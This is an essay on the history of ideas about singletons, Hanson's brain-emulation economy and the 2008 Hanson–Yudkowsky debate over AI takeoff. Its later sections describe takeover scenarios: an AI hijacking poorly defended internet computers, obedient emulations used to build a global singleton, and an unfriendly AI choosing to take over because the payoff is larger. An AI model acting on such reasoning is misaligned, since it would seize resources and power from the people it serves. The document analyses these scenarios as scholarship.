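The winner may be perfectly happy with the result, so this is a coordination problem in the usual sense only if everyone considers it in advance, when nobody knows who will win and all might prefer to share. The example also shows that the ability to coordinate is not enough to recommend a singleton. Both the early singleton and the winner's would have that ability, and Bostrom preferred the early one because it was fairer.

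### All the eggs in one basket

Bostrom thought a major risk was that a singleton would turn out badly. A state can go bad too, but other states limit the damage. If it ruins its economy, competitors may overtake it. They may also invade or intervene, and some of its people may leave. New technology can reach it from abroad, and more successful societies can inspire reform or revolution. None of this would happen in a bad singleton, and the whole civilisation would go bad together. A good singleton might guard against this danger by keeping a variety of societies within it.

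The same competition that corrects bad states in this argument threatened eudaemonic ones in Bostrom's 2004 paper. Rivals punish a government that ruins its economy, but also one that gives up some output so that its people can live well. The two papers are consistent, because competition may do more good than harm among human states and more harm than good among uploads that copy themselves in an instant. But the case for a singleton then depends on when it forms, because one created too early would remove a useful safeguard before the danger the singleton was meant to prevent had arrived.

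Bostrom saw two other drawbacks. Some singletons would add layers of bureaucracy, which might waste more than coordination saved. Trying to prevent a singleton could be dangerous, but so could creating one, especially if a nation tried to do it by force in a "multipolar world" of powerful opponents. This is the earliest use of "multipolar" found so far in his writing on singletons. He cited no theorist of polarity and did not say how strong an agency must be to count.

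### From bands to global bodies

Bostrom thought the singleton hypothesis was more likely to be true than false. His first reason was a historical trend, for which he cited Robert Wright's book *Nonzero* (1999). People lived first in hunter-gatherer bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and they now also have regional alliances and international governance institutions. If the trend continues, it ends in a singleton.

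Good evidence supports the early part of this trend, although the trend was never smooth. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses*, a study of settlements and states since the Bronze Age, describes how many small polities gave way to far fewer large ones over 12,000 years. Large polities repeatedly rose and fell, and only occasionally jumped to a new scale.

Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, measured the trend over 5,000 years. They used the "effective number" of states, a measure that political scientists usually apply to parties and that gives large states more weight:

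*N* = 1/(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …)

Each *s* is one state's share of the total area or population. *N* is 2 for two equal states and about 1.2 if one state has nine-tenths of the total and the other has one-tenth. The long-run decline in *N* points to a single world state around the year 3700 by area and around 5000 by population. Taagepera and Nemčok warn that "projections are not predictions" and that a single century has often changed the picture completely. Bostrom set no date, so these figures are compatible with his hypothesis, but they offer no support for a singleton within the next few centuries.

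The last two centuries fit the trend less well. Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura (2016), in *Globalization and Political Structure*, report that the number of sovereign states fell from 125 in 1820 to 54 just before the First World War, then rose to more than 190. They explain the reversal with a model in which borders hamper trade, but people in different places want different public services. As transport becomes cheaper and trade grows, countries at first merge or conquer one another to remove borders. Later, it becomes better to have many small countries and let an international union regulate markets.

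*Changes and Cycles in the Scale of Settlements and Polities* offers the reply that decolonisation has "somewhat masked" a trend that continues in other ways. Each leading power has been larger than the last, from the Dutch to the British to the United States, and international organisations have appeared. Both accounts may be right about what they measure, but a singleton needs authority as well as size. Nation states took over powers that cities and provinces once had, whereas the members of the World Trade Organization still have their own armies and taxes. Assadi notes that global bodies generally cannot use force against states that defy them. The international institutions at the end of Bostrom's list are therefore a weaker kind of organisation than the states before them, and do not simply continue the series.

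Assadi adds that no state has ever ruled the whole world. The cause of the trend is also in question. *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies* describes one influential school of thought that attributes the rise of states to their ability to make war. If that is right, rivalry might lead one state to conquer the world, but that state would then have no rivals to hold it together. Bostrom needed a different reason to expect a singleton to last, and he pointed to surveillance and mind control.

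Some international relations scholars reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) argued that individuals and groups struggle for recognition, and that the logic of anarchy channels this struggle towards a global monopoly on legitimate organised violence. Such a state would be one kind of singleton. Bostrom did not cite Wendt, although their papers appeared only a few years apart.

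Bostrom also gave reasons that did not depend on the long trend. He expected better surveillance, lie detection and communications to make a singleton easier to create, though cryptography might make a centralised one harder to create. A catastrophe could also increase support for a singleton, as the world wars had led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. That precedent is weak, since neither organisation had either of the two powers in his definition.

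His remaining reason was that one agency might gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology and use it to stop others from catching up. In that case a singleton could form even if the number of states had been rising for a century. This argument depends on how large a lead the agency could gain and whether it could act before its rivals copied the breakthrough.

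## Robin Hanson's economy of brain emulations

In 2004 Bostrom feared that uploads would copy themselves until their incomes fell to subsistence. Hanson had described the same mechanism ten years earlier, but thought the outcome could be acceptable, perhaps even good. Over the next two decades he turned it into the most developed picture of a future with many competing minds and no ruler.

### Copying a contract lawyer

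In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) argued that if artificial intelligence proved extremely hard to design, people might learn to copy a mind before they understood how one worked. A programmer who understands a computer language can translate a program from it into a new language without understanding the program. Similarly, engineers with good models of single brain cells could reproduce a whole brain without knowing how it thinks. The article appeared in the magazine *Extropy* and grew partly out of discussions on the Extropians list.

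To show what copying would do to wages, Hanson imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The copy would have to find its own job, but would already be a trained lawyer and could start earning almost at once. The lawyer might reasonably agree if she expects the copy's wages to support a life worth living. If wages are high enough, the copy could even start out in debt for its brain and body and still be glad to exist.

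The same reasoning applies to each further copy, until a lawyer's wage falls to the lowest income she would accept for a copy. Most uploads may find the idea repellent, but a few willing ones are enough to push wages down this far, as long as they can't conspire to keep wages up. Their copies will displace lawyers who hold out for more. A large fraction of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one person.

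Hanson saw two possible lower limits on wages. Copying could stop because no capable upload thought another poor copy worth making, or because a copy could no longer pay for its own upkeep. He expected wages to fall below the first limit because the population's values would change. Lenders would look for the few capable people who valued life even when it was hard, since their copies would be the most likely to repay, and these people's values would soon dominate.

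However, selection would favour lineages that earned the highest long-run return, whether they invested in new copies, skills or rest, and would not favour copying for its own sake. Their members would probably also see the end of a short-lived copy as little worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much.

### Who gains and who loses

In an invented example, an island has 100 people, all of whom work. Output is proportional to √(*L* × *K*), where *L* is the number of workers and *K* is the amount of capital, such as land, buildings and machines. Under this rule, half of all income goes to workers and half to the owners of capital. Each worker earns $50,000 a year, so wages total $5 million and capital income is also $5 million.

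Then the islanders learn to copy workers. A copy does the same work as a person and costs $5,000 a year to run. As long as the wage is above $5,000, somebody can profit by lending a new copy the money it needs, so copying continues until the island has 10,000 workers. With a hundred times the labour and the same capital, output rises by a factor of √100, or ten. Workers still receive half of output, which is now $5,000 each.

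| | Before copying | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 10,000 |
| Total output | $10 million | $100 million |
| Wage | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Income from all capital | $5 million | $50 million |
| Islander who owns no capital | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Islander who owns one thousandth of it | $55,000 | $55,000 |
| Islander who owns one hundredth of it | $100,000 | $505,000 |

An equal share of the capital would be one hundredth. An islander with a tenth of an equal share breaks even, and anyone with more comes out ahead. But an islander with no capital now has $5,000 a year, which is enough to run a copy but may not be enough to feed and house a human.

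Hanson reached the same conclusion without the numbers. Uploads would make the world richer, so in principle almost everyone could gain, but only people who owned something besides their ability to work would gain automatically. He advised readers to buy shares and property and to look for ways to sell part of their future wages. If voters demanded action, he would rather tax uploads and copies, and give the money to those who lost out, than impose a ban. He admitted in a footnote that, if every copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

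He also thought a ban would fail without a world government or a strong agreement among states, because some country would develop uploads anyway. Delay could even make the result less equal. Computers would keep getting cheaper, so the first few uploads could run very fast and make billions of copies of themselves before anyone else could compete.

### Growth with machine workers

The islanders in the example never add to their capital, but a richer island would build more of it. Hanson took up the question of growth in June 1998, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), and was initially sceptical. He argued that a single invention was unlikely to make the world economy grow explosively, because production needs many inputs and the one that improves most slowly holds back the rest. Even free electricity would have only a minor effect at first, because most of the price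 consumers pay is for transporting it. Hanson thought that all new technologies together might bring very fast growth in about a century and a half.

A machine that could replace human workers might be the exception, since almost everything requires labour and the supply of people grows slowly. On 30 September, Hanson (1998) announced *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* on the Extropians list, a model of just such a machine, whether upload or AI. In a later version, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, described output with a standard equation:

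*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵅ × *K*ᵝ × *M*ᵞ

*Y* is output, *A* is the general level of technology, *M* is ordinary computers and *K* is all other capital. *L* is labour, including people and any machines that can do their jobs. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input.

As long as machine workers are too expensive to build, humans do all the work, and wages rise with output per person. Better computers raise wages because they make the people who use them more productive. At some point, an investor can earn as much from a machine worker as from an ordinary computer. From then on, investors build machine workers whenever wages are high enough to repay the cost, so wages have to fall with the price of computers.

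With steady growth, the economy grows at the rate

*g* = (*a* + *αh* + *γc*) / (1 − *β* − *γ*)

where *a* is the growth rate of technology, *h* is the growth rate of the human population, and *c* is the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson chose values he considered conservative: *α* = 0.25, *β* = 0.5, *γ* = 0.02, *a* = 1% and *h* = 1.5%. He assumed that computer prices halve every two years, which makes *c* about 35%. Without machine workers,

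*g* = (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.35) / 0.48 ≈ 4.3%

and the economy doubles every 16 years, roughly as it does now. Once machines can do human jobs, labour behaves like computers, so *α* drops to zero and *γ* rises to 0.27:

*g* = (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.35) / 0.23 ≈ 45%

The economy then doubles every 18 months. Labour used to grow only as fast as the human population, but investors can now add to it as fast as they can buy machines, which keep getting cheaper.

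The fall in wages is less certain than the rise in growth. If customers insist on human service in some jobs, and those jobs keep a share of 0.05, the economy still doubles every 27 months, but human wages rise along with it. Hanson also tried a version in which machines take over one type of job after another. Each machine makes the remaining human jobs more valuable, so wages can climb for a long time before they collapse. If he is right, we can infer little about whether machines will keep raising wages from the fact that they have done so until now.

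### The numbers in *The Age of Em*

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, called uploads "ems" and tried to describe their whole society, from cooling pipes to swearing. He estimated that almost all wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of an em's hardware and utilities once employers could choose among ems copied from about a thousand people and had found about a thousand useful ways to adjust em minds.

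In the book's *Introduction* and opening chapters, Hanson estimates that the em economy "might double roughly every month or so, or even faster", compared with every 18 months in his earlier model. The new figure is shorter because factories could make workers as quickly as other equipment, and factories can make their own weight in new machinery in a few weeks, so the economy could grow about that fast.

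His other reason came from past growth rates. The population of foragers doubled about every 250,000 years, the population of farmers about every 1,000 years, and industrial output about every 15 years. The change to farming therefore made growth 250 times faster, and the change to industry about 67 times faster. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling time to between three and twelve weeks. Hanson called these "clearly fantastic predictions" from a few poorly understood data points, and two past jumps are very little evidence.

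Ems could run at speeds from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed, at a cost roughly proportional to the speed. The typical em would run about a thousand times faster than a human, and a robot body that felt natural to it would be two millimetres tall. At that speed a calendar month feels like more than eighty years, so an economy that doubles every month would seem to ems to grow more slowly than ours seems to us. The era might last only one or two calendar years before something stranger replaced it.

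There would be billions of ems, perhaps trillions, but most would be copies of the thousand humans best suited to em jobs. In a short summary for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson instead wrote "the best few hundred humans", so the exact number is not important to the argument. At any moment, most ems would be "spurs", copies that other ems split off for tasks lasting a few hours. After finishing its task, a spur would end or retire to a much slower speed.

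### Clans, firms and cities

All the copies of one original human form a *clan*. Hanson expected ems to trust their clans more than people now trust their families, because clan members share memories and character. Clans would borrow, invest, negotiate wages and take part in politics as units. A clan would be legally liable for its members' actions, so it would have a strong reason to police them. It could also advise members on careers and marriages, using the experience of millions of near-identical copies.

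Firms would be larger than today's and better managed, partly because a boss could run faster than the staff and so supervise more of them. Clans would buy stakes in the firms that employed their members, giving each side a reason to trust the other. Employers would often copy whole teams, whose members would work, socialise and retire together.

Most ems would live in a few very dense city-states. Two ems running at a thousand times human speed can hold a natural conversation in virtual reality only if their computers are within about 15 kilometres of each other, since a signal from farther away takes longer than their reaction time. Racks of hardware would take up about half of a city's volume, and pipes for cooling and transport would take up about the other half. Ems would do most of their work and spend their leisure in virtual reality, where the city would look splendid.

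No single body governs the em economy, but its separate parts could have strong governments. Hanson thought central rulers would be more feasible among ems than among humans, since a ruler could think faster than everyone else and give the most sensitive jobs to copies of itself. Shifting coalitions of clans might also dominate a city's politics. He expected fewer small wars than today but more large ones, because there would be fewer, larger cities to fight them.

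### Why there is no ruler

In the book's *Introduction* and opening chapters, Hanson argues, as Bostrom did, that to stop selection among copies, people would have to take control of almost all reproduction and enforce that control worldwide. Partial control could make things worse, since any limit on copying favours those who are best at evading it. Bostrom concluded from similar premises that humanity might need a singleton, while Hanson concluded that such control was far beyond our abilities and risky to attempt, so we should expect a world without it. In *The Age of Em* he discusses stronger global governance only briefly, as one of several variations on the main scenario.

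The two also disagreed about how bad the result would be, largely because they assumed different things about minds. Bostrom's "mindless outsourcers" break their minds into modules and lose consciousness. Hanson assumed that brains are too complicated for anyone to reorganise usefully, so ems would keep all the main human capacities, although they might care less about art, sex or parenthood. Most would have demanding jobs, close friends and comfortable virtual surroundings. He concluded that to most ems "it seems good to be an em".

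Hanson's account is more convincing over a short period than a long one. He expected the em era to end after a year or two, and by then engineers might understand minds well enough to take them apart. In 1994 he wrote that the upload era would be over once people could merge copies or split off parts of minds, and that what followed was particularly hard to foresee. Bostrom's fear concerns that later period, so both accounts could be right about different periods.

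### Assumptions about property and AI

Hanson assumed one new technology and applied the standard findings of physics, economics and other sciences to a world that had it. He tried not to be "creative or contrarian" about anything except the question itself. Where the evidence left a choice, he picked the most likely value or the simplest one. For instance, he assumed that markets would be competitive and lightly regulated. He wanted a baseline from which others could work out variations.

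Hanson's scenario depends on property rights holding. Humans would earn almost nothing in the em economy and would live on their investments, so they would rely on ems, who would be much faster and more numerous, to respect their property. Hanson had compared an upload revolt to short people killing all the tall people in one night. He argued that short people don't do this because many of their friends are tall and they would fear that some other majority might turn on them next. He noted that violence is more common between groups that live apart, and therefore wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people.

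In *The Age of Em*, humans live far from the em cities and run at a thousandth of the typical em's speed. This arrangement is dangerous by the standard Hanson set in 1994. He suggests in the book that the weak may be safe if they rely on the same institutions that the strong use to keep peace among themselves. This would protect humans as long as the institutions lasted, but a human who wanted to draw an income for two calendar years would need them to last about two thousand years of em history.

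Hanson also assumed that no one would use ems to take over. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, had questioned this in 2008, arguing that if humans can control ems well enough to keep their wealth, a government could use obedient ems to build a singleton. Hanson quoted Shulman's argument in *Total Tech Wars*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He replied that most conflicts in our society take place within systems of peace and property, and that talk of total war could help bring one about.

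Finally, Hanson's scenario required ems to arrive before human-level AI. He expected AI to be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrived, and thought that even then it was unlikely to "explode in one small place". In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he still thought it was too early to put a lot of effort into AI risk. Since then, ordinary AI software has begun to do a good deal of skilled work, and nobody has emulated a human brain, so the order he assumed now looks unlikely.

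This affects some parts of his work much more than others. His 1998 growth model applies to any machine that can do human jobs, whether or not it was copied from a brain. But his descriptions of emulations' clans, marriages and reasons for trusting their own copies all depend on minds that are recognisably human.

### Reviewers' objections

Many reviewers admired the book but doubted that anyone could know so much about the future. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander checked one of Hanson's examples of successful forecasting, a 1900 article by the engineer John Watkins. Alexander judged only eight of its 28 predictions even somewhat correct. Watkins correctly predicted telephone calls to anywhere in the world, but he also predicted strawberries as large as apples and the end of the letters C, X and Q.

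Alexander thought Hanson sometimes repeated the mistake Watkins had made with the alphabet, by assuming that people will adopt whatever is most efficient. For example, Hanson expected ems to make decisions with prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen. He had promoted these markets for decades with mixed success. Greater competition might make ems more willing to try them, but this is one of the book's weaker predictions, since an efficient institution needs someone to introduce it and others to give up power to it. Falling wages require only a few willing workers and lenders.

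Hanson expected his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and for at least 10% in any case. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, his reply on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that Alexander accepted nearly all the claims within the book's main focus, what would happen if cheap ems were the next great change. They disagreed about how likely that was, a question on which Hanson claimed less expertise.

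In a 2016 piece on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan, a friendly critic, challenged Hanson's main focus. He asked why employers who could copy anyone would not choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any private life who would serve without complaint. If they did, he argued, most of Hanson's detail about em society would be roughly the opposite of the truth.

Hanson's ems are workaholics, but he also expected them to be married and religious, because productive people today tend to be. That tendency is weak evidence about a thousand people chosen from billions, because a trait that is common among good workers may be rare among the very best, especially when employers can also select for willingness to work at the lowest wage. In his 1994 article, Hanson predicted that uploads with "the most extreme values" would soon dominate and that selection would remove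 "frills" that did not pay for themselves, which is closer to Caplan's view than to the book's.

Caplan also thought Hanson's attempts to reassure readers backfired. Hanson had pointed out that wages near subsistence were normal for almost all humans until a few hundred years ago and still are for a billion people. This shows that such a life is possible, but gives little reason to welcome its return. Hanson's better argument is that ems would be poor without being hungry, cold or ill, since comfort in virtual reality costs very little.

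Caplan also objected that Hanson used "conservatism" in an unusual sense. In a follow-up, Econlib (2016) quoted Hanson's answer that explaining every other use of each term would make the book tedious. Caplan replied that the word had one main meaning, which was not Hanson's. In the book, Hanson connects conservative values with the habits of poor farming societies, such as hard work, religion and respect for authority, and he expects ems to share them because they too would be poor.

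### Did Hanson call it multipolar?

Hanson used the word "multipolar" for this picture, but apparently only after Bostrom had made it familiar. The word does not appear in the 1994 article or in the chapter summaries Hanson published for *The Age of Em*. Bostrom drew on the emulation economy for his chapter on multipolar scenarios in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 17*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, describes Hanson as "perhaps the loudest proponent" of the view that multipolar outcomes are more likely.

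Hanson had adopted the term himself by 17 May 2015, when he asked the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from technology, to fund a new study. In the proposal, part of George Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary*, he called a scenario "unipolar" if a single actor or tight coalition dominates outcomes and "multipolar" if many independent actors are influential. He described his nearly finished book as an analysis of a "multi-polar" scenario based on brain emulation, and offered to do the same for AI that grows out of steadily accumulating software tools.

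In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended $277,435 for the software study. On a page that Hanson reviewed before publication, it defined a multipolar outcome as one in which several actors share control of advanced AI. That definition fits software better than ems, because ems would be both the advanced AI and some of the actors controlling it.

Hanson's definition suits an economist. In the same proposal he described economics as mainly concerned with "multi-polar social scenarios", which makes any ordinary market multipolar. He meant that a great many clans, firms and cities in the em world had some influence and none could dictate to the rest, whereas an international relations scholar who called that world multipolar would mean that three or more of its city-states were great powers.

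## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate of 2008

In 1998 Hanson told the Extropians that he foresaw no transition sudden enough to wipe out the world's complexity. From 12 November to the middle of December 2008, he and Yudkowsky argued about whether AI would be such a transition on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller. They debated the subject again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts and many of the comments, along with a transcript of the live debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a technical report by Yudkowsky. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, published the book while Yudkowsky still worked there.

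Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that few developments had ever carried such risks, and that some people should be working on "friendly" AI, meaning AI with goals that are good for humanity. They disagreed about whether a single AI, written by programmers rather than copied from a brain, could go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Yudkowsky framed the question as whether "a brain in a box in a basement" could race ahead of human society.

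Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that AI could make the world economy grow very fast, but disagreed about whether one project could outgrow the rest of the world combined. If it could, it might become a singleton without anyone's consent. Otherwise, the future would probably contain several powers.

Yudkowsky's word for explosive growth was "foom". Later writers tend to use it for a takeoff confined to one project, but in 2008 it had a broader meaning. Hanson titled a post about a boom that many firms would share *Emulations Go Foom*, and Yudkowsky wrote of a "collective FOOM". He suggested keeping the word for things that go very fast relative to the speaker. To specify that only one project was growing, he had to call the takeoff "local".

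### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It improves a set of tools, uses the better tools to improve the set again, and keeps the results to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart saw that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. He concluded that most tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few great insights, and that those improvements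 usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson listed information leaks, shared standards, and firms owning stakes in one another among the factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. He used leaks to explain why some past winners had gained much larger leads than others. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, and humans left chimpanzees far behind, because useful genes rarely cross from one species to another. Farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them. He expected machine intelligence to follow the pattern of farming and industry.

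Yudkowsky objected to grouping AI with farming and industry. He said that using one word, "singularity", for all of them nearly settled the argument. He would compare AI only with the origin of life and perhaps the origin of human intelligence. Hanson's own explanation makes this disagreement less of an obstacle. If leaks determine who wins, the useful question is how easily one AI project could copy another, and people can investigate that without first agreeing on historical parallels.

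### Improving the improver

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because better software changed little of what went into making software. The programmers still had the same brains and still bought their chips and electricity from other companies.

Yudkowsky argued that progress had sped up throughout history because each discovery opened the way to others, while whatever was making the discoveries stayed nearly the same. For example, scientists found better ways to think without rebuilding their own brains, and the brains that natural selection produced did not redesign natural selection. An AI that understood its own design could improve that design and then use the improved version to look for the next improvement, a process called *recursive self-improvement*.

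Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, to show how abruptly such a process might start. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The average number of further splits that each split causes is called *k*. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's reactor reached *k* = 1.0006, and its neutron output doubled every two minutes. At *k* = 0.9994, the reactor would have looked almost identical, but the reaction would have died away. Yudkowsky suggested asking how many further improvements an AI's average improvement leads to. He admitted that the comparison was inexact, since a reactor repeats one event while an AI has to find something new each time.

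He also offered a simple model, in which uploaded researchers run on the computers they design. Let *y* be the logarithm of computing power. When researchers think at a constant speed, *y* rises steadily, which is the usual exponential growth. If they think faster in proportion to computing power, then

d*y*/d*t* = *e*ʸ, so *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*)

where *C* is a constant that depends on the starting point. Suppose that computing power would double every 18 months with ordinary researchers. With uploads, the first doubling takes about 13 months, the next about six and a half, and each one after that half as long as the one before. Power would become infinite after 26 months. Yudkowsky did not expect infinity, only that growth would follow this curve for as long as ordinary progress would otherwise have continued.

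Hanson found the mathematics unpersuasive. He argued that in a real economy dozens of things speed one another up, yet the total still tends to grow exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone who picks two of them and leaves out diminishing returns can get explosive growth on paper. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had exerted roughly constant pressure on our ancestors, and equal steps towards human intelligence had not taken longer and longer. That is some evidence about progress up to human level, but Hanson was right that we can learn little from it about how hard the next steps are.

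The model also doesn't settle the central question, because it describes a whole civilisation of uploads and could be correct even if every firm in it shared in the growth.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples does favour a single project. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that has worked out how to improve itself but needs fifty years to make the changes. It then takes over all the poorly defended computers on the internet. Even if ten thousand times the hardware made it only ten times as fast, the changes would take five years, and each later improvement would run on far more machines. The AI's rivals would lose the use of that hardware.

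### Would improvements stay in one place?

In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, on 3 December, Yudkowsky explained why he expected an AI's improvements to stay with that AI. He imagined two AIs seeing an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of an apple and builds further ideas on it. Even if they run the same program, they then think in different languages, and AIs with different designs differ even more. AI researchers in 2008 could buy a database of chess games but not a ready-made understanding of chess. He expected each AI to find it easier to learn for itself than to import what another had learned.

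Hanson replied three days later, in *Shared AI Wins*, that new technologies usually start out in many forms and then settle on a few standards. Academic researchers had little reason to make their systems compatible, but companies with customers would have reason to. He separated a mind's *architecture*, its most important and least modular features, from its *content*, the many small parts that people can add or swap. If AI improves mainly by gathering content, a whole industry can grow quickly without any firm getting far ahead, but if it improves through a few deep insights into architecture, whoever has them may win.

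Yudkowsky believed that intelligence was mostly architecture. Hanson asked for evidence that many powerful insights were still waiting to be found. Twenty insights that each made a system twice as effective would multiply its ability by about a million, and he thought an AI would need far more than that to take over the world. He also doubted that anyone could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into a clever design. He thought programmers would have to find a way to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

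### Doing without trade

A project that buys most of what it needs has to share its gains with suppliers and wait for them to improve. On 27 November, in *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky considered what would happen if a project could make everything itself. A nanotechnology factory could make its own solar cells and spare parts, as well as copies of itself.

He did not think this alone would give one country control of the world. Self-replication comes in degrees, since a machine might make 25% of its own parts, then 90%, then everything but one expensive chip. Other countries would be close behind, and they would also have nuclear weapons. The leading country would still need to design and debug its own weapons, which is slow even when manufacturing costs nothing.

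Yudkowsky argued that uploads would make the race much less stable. He imagined a team that has sane, working uploads one day before anyone else, in a world that already has nanotechnology. The uploads run at ten thousand times human speed, so they get more than a year of work done in an hour. They use that time to reach a hundred thousand times human speed, and get more than a decade of work done in the next hour. Yudkowsky called this scenario improbable, but used it to argue that a small lead matters more when a project contains more of its own supply chain and research.

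Hanson answered the same day with extracts from his 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky* (autarky is economic self-sufficiency). He thought futurists designing space colonies, nanotechnology factories or thinking machines kept imagining something like the small, independent tribe in which humans evolved. Modern wealth comes instead from a worldwide division of labour. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but less so than small groups that trade.

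Yudkowsky pointed out that a typical computer has its own processors and does not send hard calculations to distant, specialised ones. The example is now dated, since people who use AI today mostly do send their calculations to such processors, and the companies that serve them depend on a long chain of chipmakers and power suppliers. Hanson has been right about trade so far. But Yudkowsky's argument was about what happens once machines can replace the people in that chain, and present dependence on those people is weaker evidence about that.

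### Shulman's route to a singleton

Hanson argued for a shared takeoff using the case he knew best, brain emulation. In *Emulations Go Foom*, on 22 November, he supposed that almost nobody would put a trillion dollars into a project with a 1% chance of success, but that dozens of groups would try once an attempt cost less than a billion. He could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he thought rivals could soon copy a success and the leader would be little more than a year ahead. The first to succeed might not be the first to sell emulations or to make them cheap. He thought a leading nation might dominate the world, but no more than Britain did after the Industrial Revolution.

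Shulman replied in the comments that copying one person could create a cartel of unprecedented size and unity. He imagined a government that scans a few able and loyal people. It tests copies of them exhaustively, keeps the loyal versions, and regularly restores the working copies from saved files so that their values do not drift. Some copies control military robots and watch the population, which makes rebellion hopeless. Others do research at thousands or millions of times human speed. The state then extends its control to the rest of the planet, creating "a global singleton with the values of the national project". Shulman thought social democrats or libertarians might do this as readily as a dictator if they feared the alternative was a ruinous race for space.

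In a guest post the same day, he explained why a modest lead might grow. Let *s* be the researcher-years a project has spent on improving emulations, *h* the amount of hardware it has, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Then

d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

because the emulations do the research, and the research lets the same hardware run more of them. If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, the stock of research doubles at regular intervals, and a project with ten times the hardware doubles it in a tenth of the time. A doubling time of a year would fall to about five weeks. Shulman concluded that a government able to commandeer its country's data centres might set off an explosion where a small firm would only creep forward.

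Hanson called this "a basic economic confusion". He said that a firm that profits from emulations becomes rich but gains no special advantage at finding the next improvement, because anyone else with money can invest in research too. Yudkowsky answered that the leader gets its researchers at cost while others pay the market price. The leader has that advantage only if it keeps its best emulations off the market, so they again disagreed about whether a project would share. Hanson also expected firms to scan people for their sanity and earning power rather than their loyalty, and he thought copies would quarrel, as twins do.

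The next day Shulman turned to Hanson's hope that humans would keep their property in a world of emulations. He imagined millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, who rent space in Google's data centres. Copies of Bob have learned a new programming language, and Google is about to evict every Alice for falling behind on the rent. Most other emulations expect the same fate soon. Shulman argued that humans will probably lose their property if the emulations resist, and that if they submit, their owners control them well enough to create a singleton.

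Later in the debate, Hanson answered this dilemma by arguing that emulations would need the same laws themselves, an argument he used again in *The Age of Em*. People who obey a court order would not necessarily obey someone trying to rule the world. But Shulman's example is a hard case for this answer, because emulations who expect the law to end their lives soon have little reason to defend it.

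### Total war

On 29 November Hanson answered both opponents in *Total Tech Wars*, on Overcoming Bias. He wrote that people can see any new technology as a war, because some gain more from it than others. If one side believes the other will accept only complete victory, it will refuse to trade, put everything into winning and tolerate little dissent at home. Its opponents then have to do the same, so "a total war exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". Hanson wanted firms to seek ordinary profits and come to depend on one another. He added that governments tend to overestimate the benefits of being first, and have wasted a lot of money on races that did not matter.

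If this is right, predictions about the number of powers can do harm, because a writer who persuades governments that only one power can survive may help to bring that about. However, Hanson's argument gives no reason to think the prediction false, and he accepted that a group with enough evidence of others' intentions might have to fight.

Yudkowsky had never used the phrase "total war" and disliked it, preferring "winner take all". He described three possible landscapes. On a smooth one, nobody dominates even if every project keeps its discoveries secret. On a steeper one, the leader dominates if projects keep secrets but not if they share. On a landscape with cliffs, one discovery can give a project the option of taking over even if everyone has shared everything until then. Hanson's self-fulfilling prophecy works only on the steeper landscape, where Yudkowsky placed nanotechnology. He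 placed AI on the landscape with cliffs.

Yudkowsky added an example with invented payoffs. An unfriendly AI with a decisive lead can trade for a payoff of 10 or take over the universe for a payoff of 1,000, so it will take over. If failure is worth nothing, it should try even when its chance of success is only slightly above 1%. Hanson did not dispute what such an AI would do, but he wanted an argument that an AI would ever have the option of taking over.

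### "Singletons Rule OK"

Yudkowsky replied at greater length the next day, in *Singletons Rule OK*. He defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to leave a "local entity" with the option of becoming a singleton in Bostrom's sense. He treated the existence of that option as a fact about the world, and said that whether the entity takes it, and what it does afterwards, depends on its goals. A singleton might seize every atom for its own purposes or leave people alone.

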